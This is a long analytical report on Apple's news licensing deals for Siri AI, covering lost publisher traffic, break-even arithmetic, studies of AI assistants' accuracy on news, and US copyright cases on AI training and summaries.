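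It is harder to say how much of the fall in news traffic is due to AI. US visits to top news sites fell by about 30% between November 2024 and August 2026, according to data in *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026). But there was a presidential election in November 2024, and people read far more news than usual that month. Total page views measured by Chartbeat fell only 6% from 2024 to 2025, which the company considered normal. Its figures for search traffic showed much larger falls, of 60% for small sites and 22% for large ones. In September, *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* (Southern, 2026) reported that the decline in visits from Google Search had since steepened to 40% in a year.

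Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* reports the figures most relevant to Apple's partners, which come from TollBit, a tracker of AI bots. The rate at which people clicked from AI tools to websites fell from 0.8% in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.27% in the fourth. For sites with AI licensing deals, it fell from 8.8% in the first quarter to 1.33% in the fourth.

Licensed sites were therefore still getting clicks at about five times the overall rate, but this doesn't prove that licensing increases clicks. AI companies tend to license well-known publishers, whose links people may be more likely to trust.

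People using ChatGPT clicked through to websites 17% more in the second quarter of 2026, according to DataDome, a bot-detection company cited by Digiday. Smaller publishers may see little of this increase, because 95% of ChatGPT's outbound clicks go to a handful of sites, according to *AI Search Isn't Replacing Google, It's Layering On Top* (Jarboe, 2026).

People report clicking much more often than these measurements suggest. In a survey covering 27 markets, Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 9% of respondents used chatbots for news and 4% of respondents always or often clicked through to the original source, which would be more than four in ten chatbot news users. Many of them probably overestimate how often they click, though people who seek out news may also click more than people asking about recipes.

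### How well this evidence applies to Siri AI

None of these studies measured Siri AI, and its design will probably lead to fewer clicks than Google's. Someone who asks a question aloud while driving may never look at the links. Chapekis and colleagues note that even on a phone screen, Google may hide an overview's sources until the user taps "Show more". If Apple similarly hides its links, fewer users will see them.

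Google also shows ordinary search results below its overviews, and those results receive most of the remaining clicks. If Siri AI shows only an answer and a few source links, users have fewer ways to reach a publisher. Agarwal and Sen had a third group use Google's AI Mode, a conversational search tool closer to Siri AI. Participants who kept using it clicked through to publishers much less than the control group. However, many others dropped out or bypassed it, so this result is only suggestive.

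Pew's 1% is the most useful starting point for estimating Siri AI's referrals because it measures how often people click on the sources of an AI answer. The declines of 38% and 58% measure the clicks that a summary takes away from a page of search results, so they help estimate what publishers might lose only when someone asks Siri AI instead of using a search engine.

All three studies also provide little evidence about breaking news. Google turns off its overviews for some news searches, particularly those about developing events, according to the Reuters Institute, and only 5% of the summaries in Pew's study linked to news websites. A user who hears that a bank has failed might be much more likely to read on than someone who asks how long to boil an egg, but someone who only wants an election result has little reason to tap a link.

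### When a licence makes up for lost visits

A publisher can combine all this in a simple calculation. Let L be its yearly licence income, R the new visits that Siri AI's links bring, V the visits it loses, and a the average value of a visit. Its net gain is:

L + a × R − a × V

The publisher breaks even when V = L / a + R.

Suppose a visit earns 2 cents from advertising, and one visit in 4,000 leads to a subscription worth $120 a year. Subscriptions add an average of 3 cents per visit, so each visit is worth 5 cents. Licence income of $667,000 from Apple, as in the earlier example of a 2% share of the pool, would cover the loss of 13.3 million visits.

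New referrals from Siri AI slightly raise the number of visits the publisher can lose before the deal costs it money. If Siri AI uses the publisher's articles 20 million times and users tap its link 1% of the time, the publisher gains 200,000 visits, which raises the limit to about 13.5 million.

With a fixed pool, the publisher could earn the same $667,000 for 200 million uses if everyone's use grew tenfold. The table shows its break-even point in both cases, with the lost visits also given as a percentage of uses:

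| Value of a visit | 20 million uses | 200 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | 33.5 million visits (168%) | 35.3 million visits (18%) |
| 5 cents | 13.5 million visits (68%) | 15.3 million visits (7.7%) |
| 20 cents | 3.5 million visits (18%) | 5.3 million visits (2.7%) |

At 20 million uses and 5 cents a visit, the publisher would have to lose a visit in two out of three uses for the deal to leave it worse off, which seems very unlikely. At 200 million uses, losing about one visit in every 13 uses would be enough, because the licence income stays the same while more readers are at risk.

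The Google experiment gives a rough idea of whether such a loss is plausible. People made 38 clicks to outside websites per 100 searches with an overview. If each question to Siri AI replaced one of those searches, a publisher that would have received a fifth of the clicks would lose 7.6 visits per 100 answers. That is almost exactly the break-even point for 5-cent visits at the higher level of use.

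A publisher deciding whether to sign a deal with Apple should count only the visits it could keep by refusing. That number may be close to zero if Siri AI can answer from a rival's article, but much higher for a local paper with the only report on a council vote.

The hardest number to estimate is a. Agarwal and Sen argue that licence payments may replace some lost advertising revenue, but not the subscriptions, audience data and brand recognition that come from direct contact with readers. A publisher that counts only this month's lost advertising will therefore overvalue the licence.

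### Whether those readers would have visited anyway

Apple's defenders could reply that many people who ask Siri AI about the news would never have visited a publisher's site, and there is good reason to think this is partly true. In the Google experiment, 54% of searches still ended without a click to an outside website when the overviews were hidden. Up to 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to a publicly available site, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. People may also ask Siri AI questions they wouldn't have bothered to search for.

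People who get news from chatbots are often keen news readers, so publishers could lose more visits from them. The Reuters Institute found that 18% of the most intensive news consumers used chatbots for news, compared with 7% of people who get news once a day. Only 1% of all respondents called AI their main source of news, so most of these users probably still visit news sites. The survey doesn't show whether they visit less than before.

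Apple could settle the question with an experiment like Agarwal and Sen's. It could turn off news answers for a small, random group of users for a few weeks, then compare how often those users and other users visited publishers' sites. Apple would need to count visits through search and other routes as well as taps on Siri AI's links, preferably as group totals to protect users' privacy.

Publishers can't easily do this themselves, and they may not recognise the visits Siri AI sends. If Siri AI's links don't include their source, publishers would see these as visits of unknown origin, which often begin in apps, emails or messages. Chartbeat found that visits of unknown origin rose from 7% of traffic in 2024 to 10% in January 2026.

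Publishers could also use Siri AI's delay in the European Union to estimate the effect. The Guardian, for example, could compare visits from iPhones in Ireland, where Siri AI isn't available, with visits from iPhones in Britain, where it is. If British iPhone visits fell relative to Irish ones after Siri AI's release in September, but Android visits did not, Siri AI would be a likely cause. The effect may be too small to detect at first, because Siri AI works only on newer iPhones.

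## Whether licensed news makes the answers more accurate

Apple said in November that its partnerships would help Siri AI give responses that are "even more timely and accurate". The announcement included no error rate for the assistant and no comparison of its answers with and without the partners' articles. Apple may have tested this privately, but it has published nothing that would let others check the claim.

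An earlier Apple feature had produced false headlines from professional journalism, and a licence would not have prevented them.

### The notification summaries

In autumn 2024, Apple added a feature to iOS 18 that summarised notifications. If the BBC's app sent three alerts, a small model on the iPhone condensed them into a line or two, which appeared beside the BBC's icon. A reader could easily mistake Apple's wording for the BBC's.

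According to Tom's Guide's *Apple’s Siri news fix has a big Gen Z problem*, one of these summaries in December 2024 made it appear that the BBC had reported that the murder suspect Luigi Mangione had shot himself, which he had not. A few weeks earlier, the feature had turned a New York Times alert about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, into "Netanyahu arrested". The BBC complained to Apple, and Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, urged the company to withdraw the feature. Apple first promised clearer labels, then suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps in January 2025.

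Most users were without the summaries for about eight months. Apple restored them in a test version of iOS 26 in July 2025 and released the finished system in September. MacRumors overstated the length of the suspension, putting it at more than a year.

The BBC's alert about Mangione was true, and the model had its text. The model introduced the error when it shortened that text, so a lack of access to good journalism didn't cause it.

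The episode shows that an AI feature can turn accurate reporting into a false statement and attribute it to a publisher. It is weak evidence of how often Siri AI makes mistakes now, because an alert of a dozen words leaves out context that a full article would supply, and the model was small even by the standards of 2024.

### Which errors a licence can prevent

An answer about the news can go wrong in four main ways. The Copilot and Gemini examples in the table below come from the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a large test of AI assistants by public broadcasters.

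| What goes wrong | Example | What a licence could change |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant finds no relevant page | The only report on a council vote is behind a paywall | It could supply the report, if the newspaper is a partner |
| It chooses an outdated or poor page | Copilot said a bird flu vaccine trial was under way, citing a BBC article from 2006 | A direct feed could include clear dates and corrections, but Apple's software would have to use them |
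| It misreads a correct page | "Arrest warrant" becomes "arrested" | Very little |
| It credits a claim to the wrong source | Gemini attributed claims about the Los Angeles fires to CBC News, but none of its five links led there | A feed could label who wrote each article, but the model could still credit the wrong publisher |

Republished articles are harder to attribute correctly. In a companion guide to AI errors, the EBU and BBC list incorrect attribution of syndicated content as a separate category. If Apple receives an Associated Press report directly from the agency, Apple at least knows who wrote it.

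The value of a licence therefore depends on how common each error is. The best evidence comes from *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which tested six chatbots with web search for two weeks in February 2026. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the six chatbots, wrote multiple-choice questions about each day's BBC stories in six languages. Each chatbot answered 2,100 questions, and the average score was 88.1%. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 95.6%, and GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, scored lowest, at 69.0%.

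Suzgun and colleagues then had three AI models sort the 1,497 errors by cause. The third row here combines five of their smaller categories:

| Cause of the error | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot found no adequate page | 581 | 38.8% |
| It used a page on the same topic with different details | 490 | 32.7% |
| It misread, confused or overrode what it had found | 289 | 19.3% |
| Its answer was in a form that the scoring software couldn't read | 137 | 9.2% |

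All three models assigned the same category to only 54.5% of the errors, so these shares are approximate. The study also didn't measure whether chatbots credited the right publisher, since an answer could count as correct whatever source it cited.

Even so, the results give Apple's claim some support. More than 70% of the errors happened because the chatbot lacked the right page, which is the problem a licence is best suited to solve. If licences had prevented every one of those errors, average accuracy would have risen from 88% to almost 97%.

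The actual gain in accuracy would be much smaller, because a chatbot can miss a page even when it is free to read. Apple can pay for an article and still fail to retrieve it if its search software ranks the article too low.

The BBC's results in the study suggest a limit to how much a licence from one publisher can improve accuracy. The BBC tells many AI crawlers not to access its site and has threatened legal action against companies that scrape it. All the questions came from BBC stories, yet Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 90.4% correctly without ever citing the BBC. GPT-5 cited the BBC in 0.2% of its responses and scored 85.0%. Other outlets evidently had most of the same facts. Even a perfect feed of BBC articles could have corrected only about one in ten of Claude's answers.

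Accuracy would have more room to improve on ordinary questions, because users don't give Siri AI five answers to choose from. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the options in a one-day test in April, average accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71%.

A licence should help most with news that few outlets cover. When the chatbots failed to find a page, the question tended to be about very local details or people who receive little coverage elsewhere. This supports the case for signing deals with local newspapers.

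Accuracy was also lower in Hindi, at 79%, compared with 89% to 91% for the other five languages. For example, a chatbot asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian would find English sources giving 10–12%, while the BBC Hindi article gave 7%. Siri AI doesn't work in Hindi, but a similar problem could arise in Japanese, Portuguese or Spanish, since Apple has named no partners that publish mainly in those languages. The study didn't test those three, but French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish scores were all close to the English one, so a lack of local partners wouldn't necessarily make the answers much worse.

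#### Questions that contain a mistake

People often get a detail wrong when they ask about the news. If a council voted to review a library's budget, for example, a user might ask why it closed the library. Suzgun and colleagues tested how chatbots handle such mistakes by slightly changing the facts in some questions. Chatbots that scored 88% to 96% on accurate questions scored 19% to 70% on these, and the most easily misled one accepted the false detail 64% of the time.

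Better retrieval seems to help here. The chatbot that gave the most correct answers to these questions did well because it was good at finding the right source, even though another was better at noticing false premises. A partner's article on the library could therefore help Siri AI correct the user, provided the model gives more weight to the article than to the question.

Chatbots did much better in a summer 2026 test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. The test covered six chatbots and four search engines and used 30 questions based on foreign propaganda, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot caught the error. Huo (2026) reported in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle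 foreign propaganda* that the AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots.

The two results are compatible. Journalists and fact-checkers tend to debunk a famous piece of propaganda within days, so a chatbot can find their work, but nobody publishes a correction of a small mistake that one user has just made.

### Errors that remain when the source is good

The EBU, or European Broadcasting Union, is an association of public broadcasters. For its study with the BBC, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists then assessed 2,709 answers in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of them:

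| Type of problem | Answers with a significant problem |
|---|---|
| Sourcing | 31% |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 20% |
| Missing context | 14% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% |

Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. The study is therefore a rough test of what happens when an assistant is directed to a reliable source, which Apple's deals are also meant to provide.

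The assistants still made many mistakes with those sources. When the BBC asked why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, Perplexity invented two quotations and altered a third, though the BBC article it cited had the third's real wording. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with them. A licence gives Apple the correct text, but the model could still misquote it.

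A direct feed might help more with stories that change quickly. The journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The Finnish broadcaster Yle observed that assistants often combined articles published at different times. Clear time stamps in a feed could help prevent this.

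The broadcasters were not neutral judges, because they were assessing how technology companies treated the broadcasters' work while campaigning for more control over it. The "significant" label was also a matter of judgement, unlike the right answer to a multiple-choice question.

The results are also old. The EBU was still citing them in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), more than a year after the assistants gave their answers. Assistants had already been improving quickly. On the BBC's questions alone, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% about six months later, though the questions and some of the product versions had changed.

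Pete Archer of the BBC co-wrote the study's foreword, which concluded that AI assistants were "still not a reliable way to access and consume news". Thirteen months later he spoke for the BBC about its deal with Apple. The two positions can be reconciled, because the foreword also called for clear attribution and prominent links wherever a publisher allows an assistant to use its work, and a contract is one way to get them.

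### How licensed publishers fared

The most direct evidence on licences comes from a February 2025 test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. Its researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave eight AI search tools an excerpt from each article, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Every excerpt was easy to trace, because an ordinary Google search returned the original in the first three results.

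The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, according to CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. Some of the publishers had deals with the companies under test, and their results varied widely:

- **San Francisco Chronicle:** Its owner, Hearst, had a deal with OpenAI, and the paper allowed OpenAI's search crawler. ChatGPT identified one of its ten excerpts and gave no link to the article.
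- **Time:** It had deals with OpenAI and Perplexity, and their tools identified its articles more reliably than those of most other publishers, though not every time.
- **Texas Tribune:** It was a partner of Perplexity, yet Perplexity Pro cited copies on other sites for three of the ten excerpts.

National Geographic, by contrast, had no deal with Perplexity and blocked its crawlers. Perplexity's free version identified all ten excerpts from its paywalled articles.

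A licence was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a correct citation. The test can't show whether licences helped on average, because the publishers with deals differed from the others in many ways and there are too few examples to compare the two groups. Tracing a quotation is also an unusual task, and a tool that fails at it could still correctly answer a question about the same story.

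The Chronicle's result should still interest Apple's partners, since Hearst, its owner, is now one of them. A deal gives a company permission to use articles and perhaps a feed of them, but its engineers still have to connect the articles to its search software and ensure that the software retrieves them. Mark Howard, Time's chief operating officer, said that Time's AI partners intended to present its content accurately but had not committed to doing so every time. Apple has not announced such a commitment either.

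### Why Gemini's results are not Siri AI's

Apple based its models on Google's Gemini technology, so it is tempting to treat tests of Gemini as previews of Siri AI. Gemini's own results show why that would be a mistake:

| Test | Version of Gemini | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CJR, February 2025 | The Gemini app | Only one completely correct response |
| EBU and BBC, May–June 2025 | The free app, with Gemini 2.5 Flash | Significant sourcing problems in 72% of answers, the worst of four assistants |
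| Suzgun and colleagues, February 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, with web search | 95.6% and 93.7% correct, first and third of six chatbots |

Google had improved its models between these tests, but the tests also measured different skills. Even in 2025, Gemini was about as factually accurate as the other three assistants, which all had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of answers. Gemini came last because of its sourcing. In 54% of its answers, it made sourcing claims that were wrong or impossible to check, often by naming a broadcaster without linking to it. The EBU and BBC suspected that asking Gemini to use the broadcaster's sources had caused this. People asking Siri AI about the news will rarely ask for that.

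Missing or unsuitable pages caused most of the errors in Suzgun and colleagues' test, so the search system probably affects accuracy more than the model family does. Because Siri AI uses Apple's own search system, it could be more or less accurate than Gemini.

Scire's test of Siri AI can't show whether licensed news makes the answers more accurate, because she did not score them for factual accuracy. Three answers would also be too few to estimate an error rate.

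### Which sources Siri AI should favour

If a partner and another outlet have equally good articles, Siri AI might prefer the partner's, though Apple hasn't said so.

Scire's test weakly suggests that Siri AI didn't strongly favor the publishers on Apple's list on the first day. For Boston news, it linked to two television stations outside the list but not to WCVB, the local ABC station, which belongs to Hearst. But Apple hasn't said whether the Hearst deal covers television stations, so this may mean nothing.

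AI search systems cite some news outlets far more than others. In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025), the 20 most-cited news sources accounted for 67.3% of news citations by OpenAI's models, 31.9% by Google's and 28.5% by Perplexity's. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) compared citations by seven AI systems with visits to news sites around the world. The most-cited outlets overlap substantially with the most popular ones, but with consistent differences, and the systems' citations resemble one another more than they resemble readers' visits. If Apple favoured its partners, it would add a commercial preference to rankings that are already uneven.

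Whether favouring partners improved the answers would depend on which sources they replaced. An Associated Press report would almost certainly have been a better source than the DailyAI roundup in Scire's test. But if an independent local paper broke the library story, favouring a partner's rewrite could introduce errors and would deprive the paper of credit. It would be better to favour the outlet that did the reporting, whether or not Apple licenses its work.

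Partners may have an advantage even if Apple's ranking treats all publishers equally, because Siri AI could use a partner's paywalled investigation but not a similar one that The New York Times had marked as paywalled.

#### From the BBC to Newsmax

Apple's partners range from the BBC, which has a duty to be impartial, to Newsmax, a conservative American television channel. In 2025 Newsmax agreed to pay $67 million to settle a defamation suit by Dominion Voting Systems over its coverage of the 2020 election. Its inclusion suggests that Apple did not choose partners for accuracy alone.

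There are sensible reasons for a politically broad list of publishers. Someone who asks how conservatives reacted to a court ruling should get an answer based partly on conservative outlets. Users may also trust the assistant more if it draws on sources they know, and Apple has a commercial interest in keeping users of all political views.

Having many news partners becomes a problem when two of them disagree about a fact. If one reports that an official count is complete and another reports that it is fraudulent, Siri AI could repeat whichever article it finds first, or present the claims as equally likely. Neither approach would be reliably accurate if the evidence supports only one claim. The assistant would need to check court records or official results, or at least name the source of each claim.

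Assistants have had trouble attributing claims to the people who made them. In the EBU and BBC study, Copilot presented a Czech politician's praise of NATO in an interview as fact. The same could happen with an opinion column from The Guardian or The Telegraph. A licence might help here, because publishers could clearly label opinion in the articles they send.

#### Whether younger users want other sources

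Amanda Caswell of Tom's Guide supports paying publishers but argues that a short list of established ones doesn't reflect how people now follow the news. Caswell cites these survey results:

- Worldwide, 30% of people call social media and video platforms their main source of news, up from 22% five years ago.
- Among 18- to 24-year-olds who get news from social media, 51% pay most attention to individual creators, and 39% to traditional news organisations or journalists.
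- In the US, 38% of adults under 30 regularly get news from influencers, compared with 8% of people aged 65 and over.

Caswell worries that Siri AI could give accurate answers that "still feel a day behind the conversation". For example, the assistant might repeat an official statement but miss an eyewitness video that contradicts it.

These figures show where young people find news, which is a poor guide to where an assistant should look for facts. The journalists in the EBU and BBC study criticised assistants for relying on Reddit threads and satire. Software can't easily distinguish creators' videos that are excellent reporting from those that are pure speculation. People can also get a favourite creator's view without Siri AI.

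Caswell's argument is stronger for the questions young users are likely to ask. Someone who has just seen a video of an explosion may want to know whether it is real. If Siri AI draws only on established newsrooms, it may be unable to answer until one of them covers the video. Caswell suggests that it start with what journalists have verified, state clearly what remains unconfirmed, and acknowledge credible first-hand accounts. That would make Siri AI more useful in the first hour of a story, though it would have to tell users when nobody knows yet. The assistants that the EBU and BBC tested in 2025 were bad at this, declining only 17 of 3,113 questions.

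## What Apple may use without a publisher's permission

A publisher can charge Apple for permission only if Apple needs it. If the law lets Siri AI answer from any free web page, a licence is worth buying only for extras such as paywalled articles or a faster feed. If Apple needs permission for each article, a licence also protects Apple from lawsuits.

Suppose the extras in a newspaper's licence are worth $1 million to Apple, and that without a licence Apple would have a one-in-four chance of losing an $8 million lawsuit. Apple should then be willing to pay up to $3 million: $1 million for the extras and $2 million to avoid the risk. A court ruling that removed the risk would cut that maximum by two-thirds, even if the journalism stayed the same. The nine-figure budget that Mendes relayed in August may include some allowance for legal risk, but nobody outside Apple knows how much.

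Even a ruling in publishers' favour would have a limited effect on the price of ordinary news, because Apple could still get the same facts from a cheaper newspaper.

### Four kinds of copying

Apple could use a local paper's article about a library closure in four ways:

| What Apple does | What the user sees | Why a court might treat it differently |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a model on it | Usually nothing from the article | The model learns general patterns from millions of texts |
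| Copies it for retrieval | Nothing directly | The copy may last only seconds, but Apple makes it to answer a question about this story |
| Shows a summary | A retelling of the article | The user may no longer need to read the original |
| Reproduces passages | The newspaper's own sentences | This is closest to ordinary copying |

Most of the important rulings so far are about training. Apple's announced deals cover the other three uses, so an AI company's win in a training case wouldn't necessarily help Siri AI.

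### Facts are free, but a writer's expression is not

Copyright protects the way a writer tells a story, but anyone can use the facts in it. In 1991 the US Supreme Court confirmed that copyright doesn't protect facts, even if they took effort to collect. Siri AI can therefore repeat the main finding of a newspaper's year-long investigation.

Suppose the local paper reports that the council voted 5–4 on Tuesday to close the Elm Street library, which will save $240,000 a year. Its article opens with children in the front row who stop colouring to count the raised hands.

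If Siri AI answers that the council voted 5–4 to close the library and expects to save $240,000 a year, the answer contains only facts. The newspaper would probably have no copyright claim over it, even if the user never visits the newspaper's site.

If Siri AI instead describes the children putting down their crayons to count hands, then retells the rest of the article scene by scene in the same order, it probably copies protected expression, even if it changes a few words. Copyright protects the reporter's choice and arrangement of details, but not the fact that children attended.

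Many answers will fall between these two. There are also only a few sensible ways to state the result of a vote, and under the merger doctrine, US courts usually won't protect wording that anyone would need to express the same idea.

American law has an exception for very fresh news. In 1918 the Supreme Court sided with the Associated Press against a rival agency that was taking its news and selling it. Later courts have narrowed this "hot news" rule so much that suing Apple under it would be risky.

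### Fair use in the United States

Fair use allows some copying of protected expression without permission. US courts weigh four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it gives the material a new purpose
2. the nature of the original work
3. how much of the work the user copies, and how important that part is
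4. the effect on the market for the work or its value

The first factor favours Apple less for news answers than for training, because a newspaper article and a Siri AI summary both tell someone what happened at a council meeting. The second factor helps Apple, because courts give factual works less protection than fiction. The third depends partly on whether a court looks at the whole article Apple copied or only the few sentences in the answer.

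The fourth is the hardest to predict. Publishers can cite evidence that AI answers reduce visits to websites, but copyright isn't meant to prevent the loss of a reader who skips an article because Siri AI supplied the facts. Experts quoted in Law360's *News Orgs Need To Show AI Uses More Than Just Facts* said that news organisations suing over training must show that chatbots use their prose or dilute the market for human journalism.

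Reporting the news doesn't automatically make copying fair use. In 1985 the Supreme Court ruled against The Nation, a magazine that had printed about 300 words from former president Gerald Ford's unpublished 200,000-word memoir. Time magazine had agreed to pay for an excerpt but cancelled after The Nation's article appeared, withholding $12,500. Apple would have a stronger case for copying from a published newspaper article, because the Court gave considerable weight to Ford's right to publish first. Still, the case shows that even a short extract can infringe copyright if it takes the most valuable part of a work.

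### What courts have decided about training

*Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reports that, as of 5 November 2026, US courts had not settled whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work. The main rulings reached different results on different facts.

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) explained. Anthropic settled with the authors for $1.5 billion, and a judge approved the settlement in July 2026, according to iClarified's *Judge Approves $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). An appeals court is therefore unlikely to review Alsup's decision on training.

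Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against 13 authors, finding that they had offered too little evidence of harm. But he warned that training could often be unlawful if a model flooded the market with competing works. Law360's *IP Notebook* describes this theory as unsettled. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that the authors have asked for permission to appeal, citing conflicting decisions on the question.

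Thomson Reuters' case against ROSS Intelligence has gone further. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write short notes on the points of law in court decisions. ROSS trained a competing research tool on these notes. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this was not fair use. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that ROSS "aspired to be a direct competitor" and used the notes for a very similar purpose.

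That reasoning could help publishers argue that Siri AI competes with their websites. But the decision binds only federal courts in the Third Circuit, which includes Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania. The best-known AI cases are in New York and California. The judges also stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

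The two sides interpret the decision differently. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, gave the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rightsholders. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argued that the court misunderstood merger and did fair use a disservice. The dispute over merger matters for news because Westlaw's notes are short and closely follow the court decisions they describe. If courts protect writing of that kind, a publisher has a somewhat better claim to a carefully written two-sentence account of a council vote.

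### The cases closest to Siri AI's answers

The ruling most relevant to Siri AI's summaries came in a lawsuit against Cohere, a Canadian AI company. The publishers suing it include at least five of Apple's partners: The Atlantic, Condé Nast, The Guardian, the Los Angeles Times and the Toronto Star. They say Cohere's chatbot retrieves their articles and produces "substitutive summaries", which copy enough of an article's expression to replace it.

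Cohere asked the court to throw out the claim over its summaries, arguing that they weren't similar enough to the publishers' articles. In November 2025 Judge Colleen McMahon let the claim continue because the publishers had given examples of answers that closely paraphrased their articles and copied some phrases.

At that stage McMahon had to assume that the publishers' factual claims were true. She didn't decide whether Cohere had infringed their copyright or whether fair use would excuse it. The two sides have since been exchanging evidence, and another judge ordered the publishers to hand over their newsroom AI policies, according to Law360's *News Orgs Must Give Cohere AI Use Policies*.

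The New York Times's case against OpenAI and Microsoft, filed in December 2023, is much larger. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that publishers in the combined litigation claim rights in 10.8 million works. US law sets a usual minimum of $750 in damages for each work infringed, if its owner registered it in time. That minimum for all 10.8 million works would total $8.1 billion, though a court might count an entire newspaper edition as one work.

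In early November the judge had not yet ruled on requests to decide the fair use question without a trial. Microsoft argues that training on news and books is fair use (Law360, *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*). The US government also told the judge that training shouldn't expose developers to broad liability (Law360, *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*). The news organisations replied that the companies want to be free to copy entire articles (Law360, *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*).

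A brief from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, is more directly relevant to Siri AI. Wikimedia supported neither side and argued that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. Wikimedia has an interest in the outcome because AI answers appear to reduce visits to Wikipedia. If a court accepted its argument, it could rule for OpenAI on training, and Apple could still need permission for some answers.

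AppleInsider's headline *Judge gives Google legal permission to steal content for AI summaries* (2026) is misleading. The judge rejected an antitrust case in which publishers argued that Google had harmed competition. Whether the summaries infringe copyright is a separate question.

### Whether Apple's own deals make permission more necessary

The fourth factor covers the market for licences as well as the market for articles. If AI companies normally pay to use news articles to answer questions, a company that does so without paying deprives publishers of that income. Apple has now signed agreements to pay more than twenty publishers for this use.

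Many lawyers object that this reasoning is circular. A publisher loses a licence fee only if Apple needed a licence, which is what the court has to decide. If every unpaid fee counted as harm, the fourth factor would always favour the copyright owner.

The federal appeals court for New York partly answered this question in 1994, in a case against Texaco, an oil company that had photocopied journal articles for its scientists. The court counted the lost fees against Texaco because publishers already had a workable system for selling permission to photocopy. It said lost fees count only in markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed", so a copyright owner can't invent a market for the lawsuit. That decision binds the judge in the Times's case.

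Judges have disagreed about whether lost licence fees for AI training count as market harm. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count them. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), Stephanos Bibas, the trial judge in the ROSS case, thought the effect on a potential market for AI training data was enough to show harm.

To show that market existed, Thomson Reuters pointed out that ROSS had paid a third party for training material after failing to get a licence, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit probes fair use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. ROSS replied that there was no market because nobody else used the notes to train AI. In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, the law professor Sag (2025) criticised Bibas for treating the fourth factor as more important than the others, but thought the finding of market harm might be reasonable because ROSS meant to compete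 with Westlaw.

Publishers have a better argument for counting the fees they lose on news answers. Apple, Google, Microsoft and others already pay for this use, so a market exists. Chhabria's objection also applied to fees for a transformative use, and a summary that serves the same purpose as the article may not be transformative.

Apple could reply that it pays for other things, such as paywalled articles, reliable feeds and freedom from lawsuits. Its contracts may include a clause, common in such agreements, stating that Apple doesn't admit it needed a licence. The deals are still useful evidence for publishers, but a court would want to know what Apple bought.

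### Copyright suits against Apple

The lawsuits against Apple concern training. Authors sued it in September 2025 over the use of their books, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple sued by authors alleging use of copyrighted books* (2025). The case, Hendrix v. Apple, was still active in early December 2026, when the authors' amended complaint drew attention to a 2025 programme called Project Borders.

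The authors say Apple bought and scanned print books for AI training because this was cheaper than licensing ebooks, according to Entangled Text's *Apple scanned print books for its AI* (2026). Apple has asked the court to keep the number of scans secret. In the Anthropic case, Alsup held that buying and scanning print books was fair use. His ruling doesn't bind the judge in Apple's case, but the authors may find it difficult to win this part of their claim.

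If the allegation is true, Project Borders shows how the law can determine the price of a training licence. A company that can lawfully buy and scan a book for $20 has little reason to pay $100 for a licence to train on it. Apple likewise has little reason to pay a news publisher if it can lawfully use the publisher's free web pages.

Other plaintiffs are at earlier stages:

- The journalist John Carreyrou and other writers sued Apple together with five other AI companies. A judge ruled that they must bring separate cases, according to Law360's *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split*.
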